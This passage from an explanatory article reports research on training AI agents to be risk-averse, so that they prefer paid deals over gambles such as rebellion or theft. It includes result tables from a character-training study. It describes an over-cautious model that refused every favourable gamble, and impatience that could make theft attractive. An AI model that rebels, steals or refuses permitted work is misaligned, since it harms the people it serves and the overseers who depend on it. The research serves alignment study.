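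A rise from 2% to 70% across such a gap is impressive, but a safeguard has to work nearly every time. If an agent faced ten such choices, each with an independent 70% chance of going well, all ten would go well less than 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also say the method isn't yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe.

Unlike a real rebellion, these gambles came with stated odds. Thornley and MacAskill worry that an agent could learn to be careful when it knows the probabilities and still be reckless when they are unclear. They suggest paying agents during ordinary training, with payments sized so that the utility of the money rises in step with the training reward. Training for a higher reward then also trains the agent to be risk-averse about money, and the trainers don't need to know what probabilities it assigns. The method has no effect on pass-or-fail tasks, because every agent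 will choose the best chance of passing, whatever its attitude to risk.

### Training from a description of a character

Developers can also train a model from a description of the kind of agent they want, instead of showing it thousands of correct choices. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of a short first-person description, all of which set *a* at 0.01. Each model learned, without seeing the description, to respond like a copy of itself that had the description in its prompt. The training used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for a riskier one with a 20% raise, but no menus of gambles with exact odds.

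The table shows how often four models chose to cooperate, averaged over medium, high and enormous stakes. The last column gives the best of three methods that trained on the test's own format.

| Model | Before training | Character training | Teacher | Best method trained on the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% | 43.3% |
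| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.6% |

All four models followed the description well when it was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models fully learned it through character training. The character-training figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best of the 12 descriptions. With the worst one, Gemma-4-31B scored 45%. Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control ...") on every model.

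Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format by hiding the choice inside a larger task, having the model commit to it with a software tool, giving the odds only in words such as "likely", or asking the model to divide a budget. This reversed the ranking on the Qwen models, where those with character training made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for the methods trained on the original format. On the Gemma models, the best of those methods did better than character training. When the odds were in words, which is the closest any of these tests came to ambiguity, the character-trained models were right at least 95% of the time. This is encouraging, although a model can turn "likely" into a number and then choose as it would with numerical odds.

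Gemma-4-31B had the highest score in the table, but it had partly learned to refuse gambles. On 64 items designed to detect too much caution, the right choice was to take a favourable gamble. The model got all of them right before training and none right after character training, even though its description included the line "I am risk-averse, not timid". When it had to divide a budget, it never put anything into the gamble, although the right share ranged from 8% to 69%. It usually answered without any calculation. A developer who tested only for recklessness would have found no fault, because the model had perfect scores on the other three changed formats, where caution was correct.

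The model's caution spread more to some kinds of gambles than to others. Its rate of risk-averse choices rose from 23% to 81% for gambles with computing time, but rose only slightly for gambles with a user's money and stayed at 15% for gambles with human lives. The small rise for a user's money is partly what the developers should want, since the description told the model to be cautious with its own resources and to follow users' preferences about theirs.

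As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to choose an immediate reward over waiting for a better one. The middle column averages the results for models trained on the 12 risk-averse descriptions. The last column shows results from the same kind of training with an unrelated character, who looks after a small-town mineral collection.

| Model | Before training | Risk-averse character | Mineral collector |
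|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

On the Qwen models, about half of the increase also appeared with the mineral collector, so some of it may come from the training method rather than from risk aversion. On the Gemma models, nearly all of it seems to come from the risk-averse character.

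Impatience would complicate the deals that Thornley and MacAskill propose. Some of the most valuable work, such as research on AI safety, is hard to evaluate when an agent hands it in, so they suggest promising to pay the agent once people can judge the work. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the $394 offer becomes about $633 after a five-year wait. At 50% a year, it becomes nearly $3,000. That is still cheap, but an impatient agent would also find a small theft today more attractive than a larger payment later.
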